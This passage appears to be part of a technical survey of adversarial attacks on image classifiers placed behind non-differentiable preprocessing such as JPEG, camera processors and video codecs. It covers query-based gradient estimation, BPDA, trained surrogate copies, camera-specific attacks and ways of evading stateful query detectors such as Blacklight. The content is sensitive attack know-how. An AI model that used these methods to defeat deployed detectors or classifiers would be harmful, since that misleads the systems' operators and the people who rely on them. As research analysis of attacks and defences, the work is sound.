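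If the first stage is curved, a large probe creates a different error, because the slope changes along the way. Let r be the largest error in a measured value, and let K be the fastest rate at which the slope can change. Berahas and colleagues' 2026 review gives a bound that, for a single pixel, becomes

error in the slope ≤ Kh/2 + 2r/h

The curvature term grows with h and the measurement term shrinks. Their total is smallest when they are equal, at h = 2√(r/K), where it is 2√(Kr). For example, suppose the first stage rounds an output value to whole levels, so r = 0.5, and the value's slope changes by at most 0.01 for each level of input, so K = 0.01. The best probe is then about 14 levels, with a slope error of at most about 0.14. With a probe of one level, the error could be as large as 1.005, enough to make a slope of 1 measure as zero. If the first stage is linear, K is zero, and the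 best probe is the largest one that keeps the pixels in their valid range.

A central difference, which compares x + hu with x − hu, cancels much of the curvature error, but estimating the full gradient takes 2d queries instead of d + 1. If the curvature can change at a rate of at most K₂, the error bound becomes K₂h²/6 + r/h, which is smallest when h is the cube root of 3r/K₂.

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker only needs the correct sign of each slope. Clark and colleagues therefore choose probes large enough for the real change in output to outweigh the noise, but small enough that curvature can't reverse the sign. If the slope is very small or the black box is very noisy, no probe size meets both conditions. The attacker doesn't know the slopes in advance, so BOND sets its limits on probe size using the estimates from earlier steps.

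Random noise in the first stage adds to the error in a similar way. If every query draws fresh noise with standard deviation σ, the difference between two outputs has noise of σ√2, and dividing by h gives a slope error of σ√2/h. If σ is one level and h is four, the error is 0.35, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 50 repeats of each probe. If the attacker can make both queries use the same random draw, such as by fixing the software's random seed, much of the noise cancels. Berahas and colleagues' 2026 review shows that the remaining noise error then doesn't grow as h shrinks, provided the noise varies smoothly with the input.

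### Query limits and detectors

Limiting the number of queries works well against gradient estimates from random directions. With 100 random directions, the cosine for the 224 × 224 colour picture is only 0.026. But a limit of 100 would still allow the 65 queries that cover a greyscale JPEG step, so the protection a limit gives depends on the first stage's structure.

Operators can also look for runs of nearly identical pictures, which gradient estimation sends and ordinary users seldom do. Blacklight, an established detector, hashes short runs of pixels from each query and flags a query that shares too many hashes with earlier ones. It can mistake harmless sequences, such as stills from a surveillance camera, for attacks. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested Blacklight on ImageNet against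 five attacks that query the whole system. With default settings, it had an average detection rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 42%.

Their own detector also checks for a pattern over time in the classifier's confidence. An attack that chooses each query based on earlier answers tends to produce such a pattern, while similar stills from a camera do not. Adding this check raised the detection rate to 100% and lowered the false-alarm rate to 6%. The detector needed 45 queries on average to identify an attack.

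This second check may not catch an attacker who is estimating a gradient. To test for false alarms, Lee and colleagues repeatedly queried a single picture with fresh Gaussian noise added each time. They counted these sequences as harmless, and the detector flagged none of them. Random-direction probes around a fixed x have the same form. The attacker chooses them all in advance, so the confidence values need not follow any pattern over time. A pattern could appear once PGD starts moving the picture, but an attacker who can reuse the measurements would need few further queries.

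Other 2026 results suggest that similarity checks are easy to evade. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that varies its queries at random so that their hashes stop matching, and Blacklight detected none of its runs. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by changing one random pixel in each sequence of pixels that it might hash. Attackers estimating a gradient know exactly what changes they made, so they could use them as part of the probe, but the detector's settings would then determine the probe size.

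In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues re-examined three newer detectors whose developers had reported that a leading evasion attack never succeeded. Two of them failed against an ordinary query attack under an L∞ budget. The third held up much better until the researchers placed the centre of the target picture inside a different photograph for every query and restored the original border at the end. Randomly cropping and resizing the queries made this attack less successful but did not stop it. The third detector also raised many false alarms on traffic signs, which look alike even when they mean different things.

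Changing the border could work even better when the attacker can see the first stage's output. When the attacker reads a classifier's scores, each new border disturbs the measurement. But in greyscale JPEG, a block's output doesn't depend on the rest of the picture, so the attacker can surround the block with unrelated images and still measure the same differences.

All these detectors require access to the queries, so they can protect a first stage that runs only on the operator's servers, but not one that the attacker can buy or download. An attacker who owns the same model of camera can run every query on it unobserved, then send the target system only the finished picture.

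## Replacing the missing gradient with an approximation

Estimating a gradient from queries can take thousands of queries at every PGD step. Athalye and colleagues proposed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which takes one query per step. The attacker runs the real first stage to get its output, then calculates the gradient as if a simpler, differentiable function had produced that output.

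Let t̂ be a differentiable function that behaves roughly like the first stage t, and let Ĵ be its Jacobian. Each step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Run the real first stage on the current picture to get y = t(x).
2. Give y to the second model and backpropagate to get v.
3. Pass v back through t̂ instead of t, which gives the replacement gradient ĝ = Ĵᵀv.
4. Take a PGD step along ĝ and return to the budget.

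Approximating the missing gradient takes very little code. The attack library in *advertorch v0.1* (2019) has a wrapper that accepts the real first stage and a substitute function to differentiate, and the rest of the attack stays the same.

When Athalye and colleagues used t̂ in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and became many times less effective against another. The gradient v depends on what the second model receives, so using t̂ in the forward pass gives the attacker the wrong v as well as the wrong Jacobian.

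The simplest choice for t̂ is the identity, which treats t(x) as x. Then ĝ = v, so the attacker takes the second model's gradient at t(x) and applies it directly to x. People who train neural networks use the same trick, called the straight-through estimator, to pass gradients through rounding steps. Athalye and colleagues used it against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, two of five image transformations that other researchers had proposed as defences. Against the strongest of the five, their attacks reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget those researchers had considered.

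### When a wrong gradient still helps

As before, g is the true gradient Jᵀv. A small step αĝ changes the loss by about α(ĝ · g), so it helps if the inner product ĝ · g is positive, which means that the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. How small the step must be depends on the curvature. If the true gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, the loss rises by at least

α(ĝ · g) − Mα²|ĝ|²/2

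which is positive for any α below 2(ĝ · g)/(M|ĝ|²). A poorly aligned replacement therefore needs shorter steps, and more of them. Athalye and colleagues also found that BPDA often takes more iterations than an attack with exact gradients.

A first stage that swaps two pixels shows how the identity can fail. Let t(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₁) and v = (2, −1). The true gradient is (−1, 2), because the second pixel feeds the output that matters most. The identity gives (2, −1), and the inner product is

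2 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −4

so the attack moves the wrong way. Suppose the loss is 2y₁ − y₂ and both pixels start at 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.5. With a budget of 0.06, the identity attack changes the picture to (0.56, 0.44). The second model receives (0.44, 0.56), and the loss falls to 0.32. The opposite move would have raised it to 0.68.

Judging a replacement requires the sign of the cosine as well as its size. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) uses the squared cosine between two filters' gradients to predict how well an attack transfers between them. In the pixel-swap example, the cosine is −0.8, so its square is 0.64, which suggests good transfer by this measure, but the attack lowers the loss.

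Under an L∞ budget, PGD uses only the signs of ĝ, so a positive inner product between g and ĝ doesn't guarantee that a step raises the loss. The step changes the loss by α times the sum of |gᵢ| over the pixels where g and ĝ have the same sign, minus α times the sum over the pixels where their signs differ. If g = (1, 2) and ĝ = (3, −1), the inner product is 1, but the step lowers the loss because the signs differ at the pixel where |gᵢ| is larger.

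For the identity, the inner product is v · (Jᵀv), and greyscale JPEG shows why this is often positive. JPEG's conversion of each block into frequency coefficients is a rotation, which preserves inner products. Let cᵢ be the coefficients of v, and let dᵢ be the average slope of the rounding step for coefficient i, measured over a change about as large as the budget. If we ignore the final clipping and rounding of pixel values, then

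v · (Jᵀv) = Σ dᵢcᵢ²

Rounding never turns an increase into a decrease, so no dᵢ is negative, and neither is the sum. With the identity, the attacker may still waste much of the budget on coefficients where dᵢ is zero because JPEG rounds them to zero regardless of the attack.

Athalye and colleagues justify the identity by noting that many defences are built so that t(x) ≈ x, but that isn't quite enough. If the first stage changes every pixel by at most r, then t(x + δ) − t(x) can differ from δ by up to 2r. When r is much smaller than the budget ε, most of the perturbation must survive the first stage. But when r = ε/2, the first stage could map both x and x + δ to the point halfway between them, which would remove the perturbation while keeping t(x) close to x.

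Some defenders have deliberately tried to break the assumption that t(x) is close to x. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes preprocessing that does this while keeping the classifier working. It may stop attacks that use the identity as t̂, but it doesn't stop BPDA in general. For example, if the first stage swaps pixels, an attacker who can query it would discover the swap by changing one pixel, and could then write the same swap into t̂.

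Running an attack for more steps doesn't correct a gradient approximation that is wrong in the same way each time. *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2021) tests a learned denoiser in front of a classifier of handwritten digits. An attack that treated the denoiser as the identity function when computing gradients caused errors on 24.65% of pictures after 40 steps and 24.70% after 100. An attack using the denoiser's own gradients reached 58.52% in 40 steps, even though it aimed for specific wrong labels, which is harder.

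### Smooth versions built by hand

The identity function can't serve as the approximation if the first stage's output has a different shape from its input. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They ran the real encoding forwards, but computed the gradient by replacing each jump from zero to one with a ramp that has a usable slope. The developers' own attack had left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The new attack reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget.

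JPEG needs very little approximation, because most of its steps are linear. It converts the colours, shrinks the colour channels, transforms each 8 × 8 block into frequencies, divides each coefficient by a number from a table, and rounds. Only the rounding has a useless derivative. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced it with

round(z) + (z − round(z))³

which never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its slope is 3(z − round(z))², so it ranges from 0 at a whole number to 0.75 halfway between two. A coefficient near a whole number therefore gets almost no gradient, which is reasonable for tiny changes but can be misleading if the budget is large enough to push the coefficient over the next rounding threshold.

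Shin and Song used their smooth approximation of JPEG in both the forward and backward passes of the attack, then tested the resulting images with a real JPEG encoder. They attacked a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in ten steps with a perturbation limit of only 1/255. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after the attack, in per cent.

| Attack built through | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
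|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| classifier alone | 1.6 | 34.6 | 47.4 | 52.0 |
| smooth JPEG, quality 25 | 62.2 | 51.8 | 46.6 | 12.9 |
| all four settings together | 9.1 | 18.0 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

At the quality it was built for, the approximation reduced accuracy from 52.0% to 12.9%. At quality 50, however, the same pictures reduced accuracy hardly more than an attack that ignored JPEG. Attacking all four quality settings together avoids this failure, but at quality 25 it leaves accuracy more than twice as high as the attack built for that quality does. An attacker who can first extract the quality setting, which takes about 70 label queries, can use the attack built for that setting instead.

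*Differentiable JPEG* (2024) adds steps that earlier approximations of JPEG left out, such as clipping pixel values and rounding down the entries of the quantization table. Its output is on average 3.47 decibels closer to real JPEG than that of the best earlier one, which corresponds to less than half the mean squared error. At strong compression, the improvement reaches 9.51 decibels.

It also offers a straight-through version. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which perturbs personal photographs to stop people training deepfake generators on them, likewise rounds normally in the forward pass and treats rounding as the identity in the backward pass. The paper describes this use of the straight-through estimator as novel, but Athalye and colleagues had already treated the whole of JPEG as the identity in 2018. The two approximations are nearly the same for greyscale pictures, because the steps before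 and after the rounding undo each other. They differ more for colour pictures, where JPEG reduces the resolution of the colour channels.

### Trained replacements can be worse than the identity

An attacker who can't write down an approximation can train a network on input-output pairs from the first stage. One might expect any such network to work better than the identity function, since it is trained on the first stage's actual behavior.

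In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found that approximating the transformations with the identity function gave a stronger attack than approximating them with trained networks. They attacked BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image transformations, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They compared both approximations with exact gradients on a version of BaRT that used only differentiable transformations. Its accuracy was 87.43% with no attack, 26.06% under the attack with exact gradients, 41.25% with the identity and 65.28% with the trained networks.

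Part of the problem was that each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks could not learn to copy a crop, which moves pixels much further. The researchers had also trained each network on untransformed pictures, but during the attack it received pictures that earlier transformations had already changed. The gradient also had to pass through several networks in turn, so one bad network could spoil it.

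Using exact gradients wherever they existed, and trained networks only for the rest, reduced accuracy on the full defence to 25.24%, compared with 52.32% when using trained networks throughout. An attacker who knows part of the first stage should therefore differentiate that part exactly.

Training a copy on outputs also optimises the wrong quantity, since the attack uses the copy's gradients. A copy that makes every picture 20 levels too dark has a large output error but the right Jacobian, except where pixel values are clipped. Adding a ripple of 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a perfect copy changes pixel values by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but can change the slope by as much as 1. Low output error on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that a copy will give good gradients, which is one reason to train it on pictures close to those under attack.

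### Signs of gradient masking

BPDA can help even when the first stage is fully differentiable, because exact gradients aren't always useful. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- An attack without gradients beats one that has them.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
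- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

A replacement gradient can also be used to test for gradient masking. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that if a system has no masking, an attack using an approximation shouldn't beat one using the true gradient. The true gradient did better in the paper's own test, but that test covered only one picture of a panda and one of a frog. It also did better against Guesmi and Shafique's defence, which uses small, differentiable filters. With a ResNet classifier, the defence kept 60.19% accuracy when the attack replaced the filters' gradients with that of the identity function, and 53.78% when it used the filters' own gradients. The lower number is the better estimate of the defence's robustness, although Guesmi and Shafique highlight the higher one in their discussion. Passing this test is limited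 evidence that a system has no masking, since a different replacement might have beaten the true gradient.

Using gradients through every step of the first stage can produce a much weaker attack than using gradients through just one. Räber and colleagues compressed each picture 50 times with JPEG before classification and attacked with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack that used gradients through all 50 rounds left accuracy at 67.92%, close to the 69.92% without an attack. Using gradients through a single round lowered it to 7.10%.

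Shin and Song's smooth approximation of rounding may explain why the gradient vanishes when JPEG is applied repeatedly. After one compression, the coefficients already lie close to whole numbers, where the approximation's slope is almost zero. Each further compression barely changes the picture but multiplies the gradient by another set of tiny slopes.

### Compression in front of an ImageNet classifier

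In their main experiment, Räber and colleagues compared the replacements on a wider range of first stages. They compressed and decompressed ImageNet pictures before giving them to a ResNet-50. Besides JPEG, they tested several neural networks trained for compression. Some of these, including Hyperprior and ELIC, are trained to keep the picture close to the original. HiFiC is also trained to make its output look like a natural photograph, so it fills in plausible detail where compression has removed it. CRDR has a setting that controls how realistic its output is.

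The trained replacement was a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and expands it again. A U-Net was trained to copy each compressor, with noise added in three of every four passes through the data to imitate adversarial perturbations. Every attack ran the real compressor in the forward pass, except the attack on the classifier alone, which ignored the compressor. The table shows the percentage accuracy that remained at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

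| First stage | No attack | Classifier alone | Identity | Trained U-Net | First stage's own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 48.76 | 10.94 | 0.98 | 78.84 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 65.68 | 18.70 | 5.19 | 8.72 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 58.79 | 40.00 | 17.98 | 16.43 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 59.52 | 44.65 | 24.04 | 11.83 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.92 | 39.36 | 28.96 | 16.30 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 59.80 | 56.36 | 47.62 | 35.88 |

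Hyperprior's own gradients were useless for attacking it, so a test that used only those gradients would make it look almost perfectly robust. When Räber and colleagues replaced them with a random vector and ran 400 steps, accuracy was 79.22%, compared with 78.92% with the real gradients. Approximating the gradient with the identity reduced accuracy to 10.94%, and using the U-Net reduced it to 0.98%, so adversarial inputs existed for nearly every picture.

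Räber and colleagues don't explain what went wrong with Hyperprior's gradients, but rounding inside the compressor is a plausible cause. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes an earlier method that replaced rounding with random noise during training but rounded normally during validation. The lead author of that method also developed Hyperprior. If Hyperprior's code handles rounding the same way, the rounding step has no useful derivative when an attacker runs the trained network.

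High-realism CRDR shows the opposite pattern. Its own gradients worked best of the four, and using the identity lowered accuracy by only about five points. CRDR adds texture of its own, which can depend on the input in complicated ways that neither the identity nor the U-Net captures. Training the U-Net to minimise average pixel error probably made its approximation worse, because that favours a bland average of the possible textures. Purifiers that redraw the image at random are even harder to approximate.

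In the JPEG row, the "own gradients" come from Shin and Song's smooth version of JPEG, so the last two columns both show approximations. The U-Net attack also ran for 100 steps, while the others in the table ran for only 10. With 400 steps, the smooth version left 0.26%, so the U-Net's apparent advantage over it may be due entirely to the extra steps.

The number of steps matters for CRDR as well. On a sample of 5,000 pictures at 4/255, an attack with the compressor's own gradients left the following accuracy at the high-realism setting:

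| PGD steps | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10 |
| 50 | 23.30 |
| 100 | 20.84 |
| 200 | 19.94 |
| 400 | 19.22 |

With only ten attack steps, CRDR looked almost twice as robust as it was. The curve is nearly flat by 400 steps, so more steps of the same attack would probably achieve little, though a different attack might do better.

At the larger budget of 16/255, the U-Net left 7.98% and CRDR's own gradients left 13.93%, but the U-Net had ten times as many steps. With 100 steps, CRDR's own gradients left 2.54%. This weakens the case for increased gradient masking, which Räber and colleagues infer from the first two figures.

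### Does realism cause the resistance?

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism, not gradient masking, makes these compressors hard to attack. Their best evidence comes from changing the realism setting within one compressor. After 400 steps at 4/255, CRDR kept 7.68% accuracy at low realism and 19.22% at high realism. MRIC, another compressor with an adjustable setting, kept 26.68% and 39.00% after ten steps. They also found that the loss around attacked pictures was about equally irregular at CRDR's two settings, which suggests that higher realism doesn't add masking.

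Some of the difference existed before any attack, because the ResNet-50 classifies realistic pictures better. On the same sample, CRDR's accuracy without an attack was 46.14% at low realism and 62.02% at high realism. The 400-step attack left 17% of this accuracy at low realism and 31% at high realism. Realism still helps after adjusting for the starting accuracy, but by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.5.

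The comparison between different compressors is much less favourable to realism. HiFiC aims for realism, yet an attack using its own gradients reduced accuracy to 11.83%. This is lower than with ELIC or the low-realism versions of CRDR and MRIC, even though HiFiC started with higher accuracy than any of them. Realism alone therefore doesn't explain why high-realism CRDR is protected.

CRDR also has some masking that standard PGD doesn't fully overcome, as Räber and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Its loss was about six times as irregular as the bare classifier's at both settings. The researchers improved the attack slightly by running the high-realism version forwards and differentiating a lower-realism version, which cut accuracy at 8/255 from 23.92% to 21.18%. This is BPDA with another version of the same compressor as the replacement, and by the test above it shouldn't beat the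 true gradient.

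## Training an imitation of the first stage

An attacker who can't write an approximation of the first stage by hand can train a network to copy it, as Räber and colleagues did with their U-Net for compression. Phan and colleagues introduced this attack in 2021 against camera processors. Their main finding was that a copy can look right but still give poor gradients, and that retraining it on images close to those under attack largely fixes this.

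### From query pairs to a copy

The attacker sends N pictures through the first stage and records the outputs. They then adjust the weights of a differentiable network t̂ to make the average error as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ |t̂(xᵢ) − t(xᵢ)|

Once the copy is trained, one backward pass through it gives a replacement gradient, however many pixels the picture has. The same copy can be used for any picture, loss or target label.

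Phan and colleagues recorded 4,200 pairs for training and 500 for checking the copy. Each query took three seconds, or five if it included photographing a screen through the lens under attack. Recording all 4,700 pairs therefore took about four hours without the photographing and six and a half with it. They estimate that an attack that measures gradients by querying needs a few thousand queries per picture. At 2,000 three-second queries per picture, attacking 1,000 pictures would take 69 days.

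Each sensor pixel in a colour camera of this kind records only red, green or blue, so the camera needs a step called demosaicing to fill in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. The researchers built a simple version of this step into their copy as a fixed first layer and put a U-Net behind it. This made training more stable and the copy more accurate.

### Why a good copy can have bad slopes

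The ripple in the previous section showed that a tiny output error can hide a large error in the slope. A bound in *TVRN* (2026), which trains a copy of the H.265 video codec, shows what else matters. Let D be the largest gap between the outputs of the copy and the first stage anywhere within a distance R of the picture. Let S be the sum of the fastest rates at which their two slopes can change. For a single output value,

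slope error ≤ 2D/R + SR/2

This bound has the same form as the bound on probe size, because both come from estimating a slope from inexact differences. With the best choice of R, it becomes 2√(DS). In the ripple example, D is 0.001 and the ripple's slope changes at a rate of up to 1,000. If the first stage is linear, the bound is 2, and the actual error reaches 1. A small D therefore guarantees accurate slopes only when both functions are smooth.

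*TVRN* concludes that training on output error also reduces the slope error. That is plausible, but training lowers the average error on the training data, while D is the worst error around one particular picture. The bound also assumes a smoothed codec, because the real one rounds. The researchers compared the copy's slopes with measured ones and fitted an upper limit of 0.99D + 0.29 to the errors, which allows an error of 0.29 even where the outputs match exactly.

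Another approach is to train on differences. Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization*, pair each input x with a near neighbour x′ and minimise

|(t̂(x) − t̂(x′)) − (t(x) − t(x′))|

When a copy is trained on differences, being too dark everywhere by the same amount no longer counts as an error. This method needs no extra queries. In a test on a simulated network of oscillators, where lower scores are better, exact gradients reached 0.048 after 200 steps, a copy trained on differences reached 0.081, and an ordinary copy reached 0.131.

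But their tests of gradient accuracy used only 7 or 10 inputs. Two photographs from a training set are usually very far apart, so comparing them gives little information about the slope at either one. An attacker using this method on pictures would have to create near neighbours by perturbing each picture and querying the first stage with the result. The attacker could also train the copy to match slopes directly, as *Jacobian-Enhanced Neural Networks* (Berguin, 2024) does for engineering models, but would first have to measure those slopes with probes.

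Training on nearby data can also go wrong. *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding* (2020) trains a network to imitate edit distance, a measure of how much two strings differ. The imitation became more accurate when it was trained on samples from the model the researchers wanted to improve, but its gradients were no use for improving that model. The researchers attributed this to overfitting. The training data need to cover the inputs the optimiser will reach next as well as those it has already visited.

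Some tasks need more accurate gradients than others. *TVRN* mixed random noise into the gradients from its codec copy while training a network to shrink videos. With no noise, the network saved 12.38% of the bit rate at equal quality. At a noise weight of 0.4, it used 3.65% more bits instead, although the noisy gradient should still have had a cosine of about 0.83 with the original. An attacker who only wants some wrong label can use much less accurate gradients, as Ilyas and colleagues showed in their experiment with mostly random signs. Phan and colleagues had harder goals.

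### The local copy

Phan and colleagues began with a copying method that Tseng and colleagues had developed in 2019 for tuning camera processors. The copy's pictures looked like the real processor's, but attacks built on it often failed. They therefore added a second round of training:

1. Train a general copy on ordinary pictures.
2. Run PGD through the copy and the classifier on each picture to be attacked, aiming for a random wrong label. Do this M times per picture, with a different random budget each time, from a single step up to slightly more than the full budget.
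3. Send the perturbed pictures through the real processor and record what comes out.
4. Continue training the copy on these new pairs to get a "local" copy.
5. Attack again through the local copy, and send the result to the real processor.

PGD searches for any change that fools the classifier behind the copy, including changes that work only because the copy is wrong. Step 3 collects the real first stage's outputs for those changes, so step 4 can correct the errors that the first attack exploited. Varying the budget probably also helps prevent the overfitting described above.

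In one example, the attacker wanted the classifier to label a picture of a snowbird "Shetland". With the general copy, the classifier gave that label with 83% confidence on the copy's output, but still labelled the picture "snowbird" on the real processor's output. With the local copy, its confidence in "Shetland" was 91% on the copy's output and 89% on the real processor's. Over the whole test, the local copy raised the success rate on both hardware processors by more than 12 percentage points at every budget.

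The final attack uses the copy for both the forward and backward passes. Athalye and colleagues had found this to be a serious mistake with cruder approximations, but it works here because the local copy is accurate near the attacked pictures. For up to 90% of them, replacing the real processor with the copy changed the classifier's confidence by less than 0.1. The final PGD run needs no queries, but each new picture needs M queries for retraining. If M were 10, the queries for 1,000 pictures would take a little over eight hours at three seconds each.

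An attacker could also use a few queries to check progress. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) describes methods that use a copy to propose candidates but keep a candidate only if it improves the true objective enough. This check would reject a perturbation that works only on the copy.

### Fooling one camera and sparing the others

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four processors. Two were hardware, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71. The other two were software. One only demosaiced the picture, and the other also applied a bilateral filter, which smooths the picture while keeping its edges. The researchers displayed each picture on a monitor, photographed it, and added the perturbation to the raw file before processing. To do this in practice, an attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the chip.

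Each processor's output went to a ResNet-101 classifier fine-tuned on processed pictures. The attack ran for 30 steps and counted as a success only if the classifier gave the wrong label chosen at random as the target. It succeeded on 93.5% of pictures with the Myriad 2 and 94.4% with the Mali C71.

Phan and colleagues then asked for more: the picture should fool the classifier behind one camera but not behind the others. Let t̂ be the copy of the target processor, c′ the wrong label, and t₁ to tₙ the processors to spare, with copies t̂₁ to t̂ₙ. The attacker minimises

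L(f(t̂(x + δ)), c′) + Σ L(f(t̂ᵢ(x + δ)), f(tᵢ(x)))

The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong label for images from the target camera. The second penalises any change in the classifier's probabilities for images from the other cameras. Taking a step on the first term and then a step on the second worked better than adding them together. The general copies were not accurate enough for this attack, even with a large budget.

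The four-pixel system shows why such a perturbation can exist. Camera A averages each pair of pixels, as before, while camera B keeps only the second pixel of each pair. If an attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the third by ε, camera B's output doesn't change. Behind camera A, y₁ falls by ε/2 and y₂ rises by ε/2, so the score 2y₁ − y₂ − 0.35 drops by 1.5ε. With ε = 0.12, the score goes from 0.15 to −0.03 and the label flips. An attack that ignored camera B could lower the score by 3ε, so keeping camera B's output unchanged doubles the ε needed to flip the label.

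With real processors, designing the attack to avoid affecting other cameras only slightly reduced its success on the target camera. The table gives percentages of pictures. "Elsewhere" is the misclassification rate on the non-target processor that the attack affected most.

| Target processor | Ordinary attack: success | Elsewhere | Camera-specific attack: success | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
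| Myriad 2 | 93.5 | 39.7 | 92.2 | 4.3 |
| Mali C71 | 94.4 | 34.3 | 93.8 | 4.8 |
| Bilateral filter | 97.3 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 4.7 |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2 | 40.4 | 98.2 | 4.8 |

Some pictures that fooled the target also affected another camera, which these averages don't show. The researchers therefore counted how often the target gave the wrong label while every other camera kept its label and roughly the same confidence. This happened for 87.6% of pictures with the Myriad 2 and 88.9% with the Mali C71.

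The ordinary attack built on the bilateral filter fooled the demosaicing processor 94.3% of the time, but the one built on the demosaicing processor fooled the bilateral filter only 40.4% of the time. The filter runs after demosaicing, so a pattern that survives the filter has already survived demosaicing, but the filter can smooth away a pattern built for demosaicing alone. An attacker who doesn't know which of two similar pipelines the target uses therefore has reason to build the attack through the longer one.

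The camera-specific attack also undermines a natural test for adversarial pictures, which is to run a suspicious file through another camera's processor and the same classifier. Matching results are good evidence that the picture isn't adversarial only if the attacker didn't know which other cameras would be used.

### Attacking through the lens

In a second experiment, Phan and colleagues perturbed the picture on the monitor instead of the raw file. The copy now had to imitate everything from the screen to the classifier's input, including the lens, the sensor and the processor. All the cameras used the Mali C71 processor, so only the lens differed. One lens was a commercial Fujinon, and the other was a Cooke triplet, a three-element design the researchers made in plastic.

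The perturbation budget was 20/255, larger than the usual 8/255 because the perturbation loses some strength between the screen and the sensor. The camera-specific attack succeeded on 90.7% of pictures when it targeted the Fujinon lens and 91.5% when it targeted the triplet. The classifier behind the other lens made mistakes on 4.5% and 5.2%, respectively. The perturbations had a different frequency pattern for each lens, which fits the researchers' explanation that each attack uses the frequencies its own lens transmits well.

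An attack that assumed the camera would leave the perturbation intact produced the chosen label 0.1% of the time, the same rate as picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels at random. Modelling the camera raised the rate to 95%. Both attacks used the triplet, the Mali C71 and a budget of 0.08, or about 20/255.

This experiment is closer to a real attack because it changes only what the camera captures. But the camera stood on a tripod, aligned with the centre of the screen, so the copy had to learn only one viewpoint.

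### Later copies of cameras and codecs

Later work often builds more physics into the copy. *CAPAA* (2025) and *VIPA* (2026) project patterned light onto an object to make a classifier mislabel it. *CAPAA* uses simulated photographs during the attack because the real projector and camera are slow and non-differentiable. *VIPA* fits a model of the projector's response, the surfaces and the light they reflect, using 20,000 training steps. These steps are computation, not queries, so they aren't comparable with Phan and colleagues' 4,200 captures.

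*TRAP* (2026), which attacks robot-control models with printed patches, copies only how printing and photography change each colour. The researchers printed a board of reference colours, photographed it, and trained a small network to predict the photographed colours from the originals. A separate geometric formula places the patch in the scene. One board supplies many colour pairs, so this is probably the easiest copy in this section to make, but a map from colour to colour can't reproduce blur or sharpening.

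*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested three cameras and found that pictures of the same scene taken 30 seconds apart differed, even under constant laboratory conditions. It concludes that attackers must optimise patches in the physical world. A copy that always gives the same output can't reproduce the variation between pictures, but Phan and colleagues' lens results show that an attack can still succeed. Their copy was trained on real photographs, which may be enough contact with the physical world when the setup stays fixed.

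Access to matching inputs matters more than a large number of outputs. *NOWA* (2025) describes a camera whose optics leave an invisible fingerprint in every picture. Simulated forgers had 7,000 of its outputs, more than Phan and colleagues used, and 10,000 unrelated public pictures, but no outputs paired with their inputs. They trained a generator to imitate the camera, and the detector still separated its fakes from real pictures with an F1 score of 0.901, where 1 is perfect. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ISPCloak*, had an easier task. They used an existing invertible camera model to give AI-generated pictures realistic sensor noise, so that deepfake detectors would classify them as photographs. This attack needs plausible camera noise but not the model's gradients, so errors in those gradients don't matter.

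Video codecs raise a different problem, because one codec has many quality settings. Pesnel, Le Tanou and colleagues (2026), in *A Projection-Based Surrogate Gradient Interpretation for Neural Codec Wrappers*, point out that learned copies usually need separate training for each codec and setting. Their alternative trains no copy. It runs the real codec forwards, takes its error e = t(x) − x, and uses the Jacobian

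I − e(e − ē)ᵀ/(Nσ²)

where I is the identity, N is the number of values, and ē and σ are the error's mean and standard deviation. They used it to train networks that process video before and after the codec. At one quarter of the original resolution, this saved 23.59% of the bit rate with an H.264 encoder, against 10.62% with a hand-built approximation of a codec.

The experiment didn't include a learned copy, so it doesn't show that the method beats one. The method's value for an attack is also uncertain, because its formula differs from the identity in only one direction out of N. Unless the classifier's gradient lines up with the codec's error, the attacker gets almost the same result as with the identity. But trying the method requires no extra codec runs, since an attack that runs the real codec at every step already has e.

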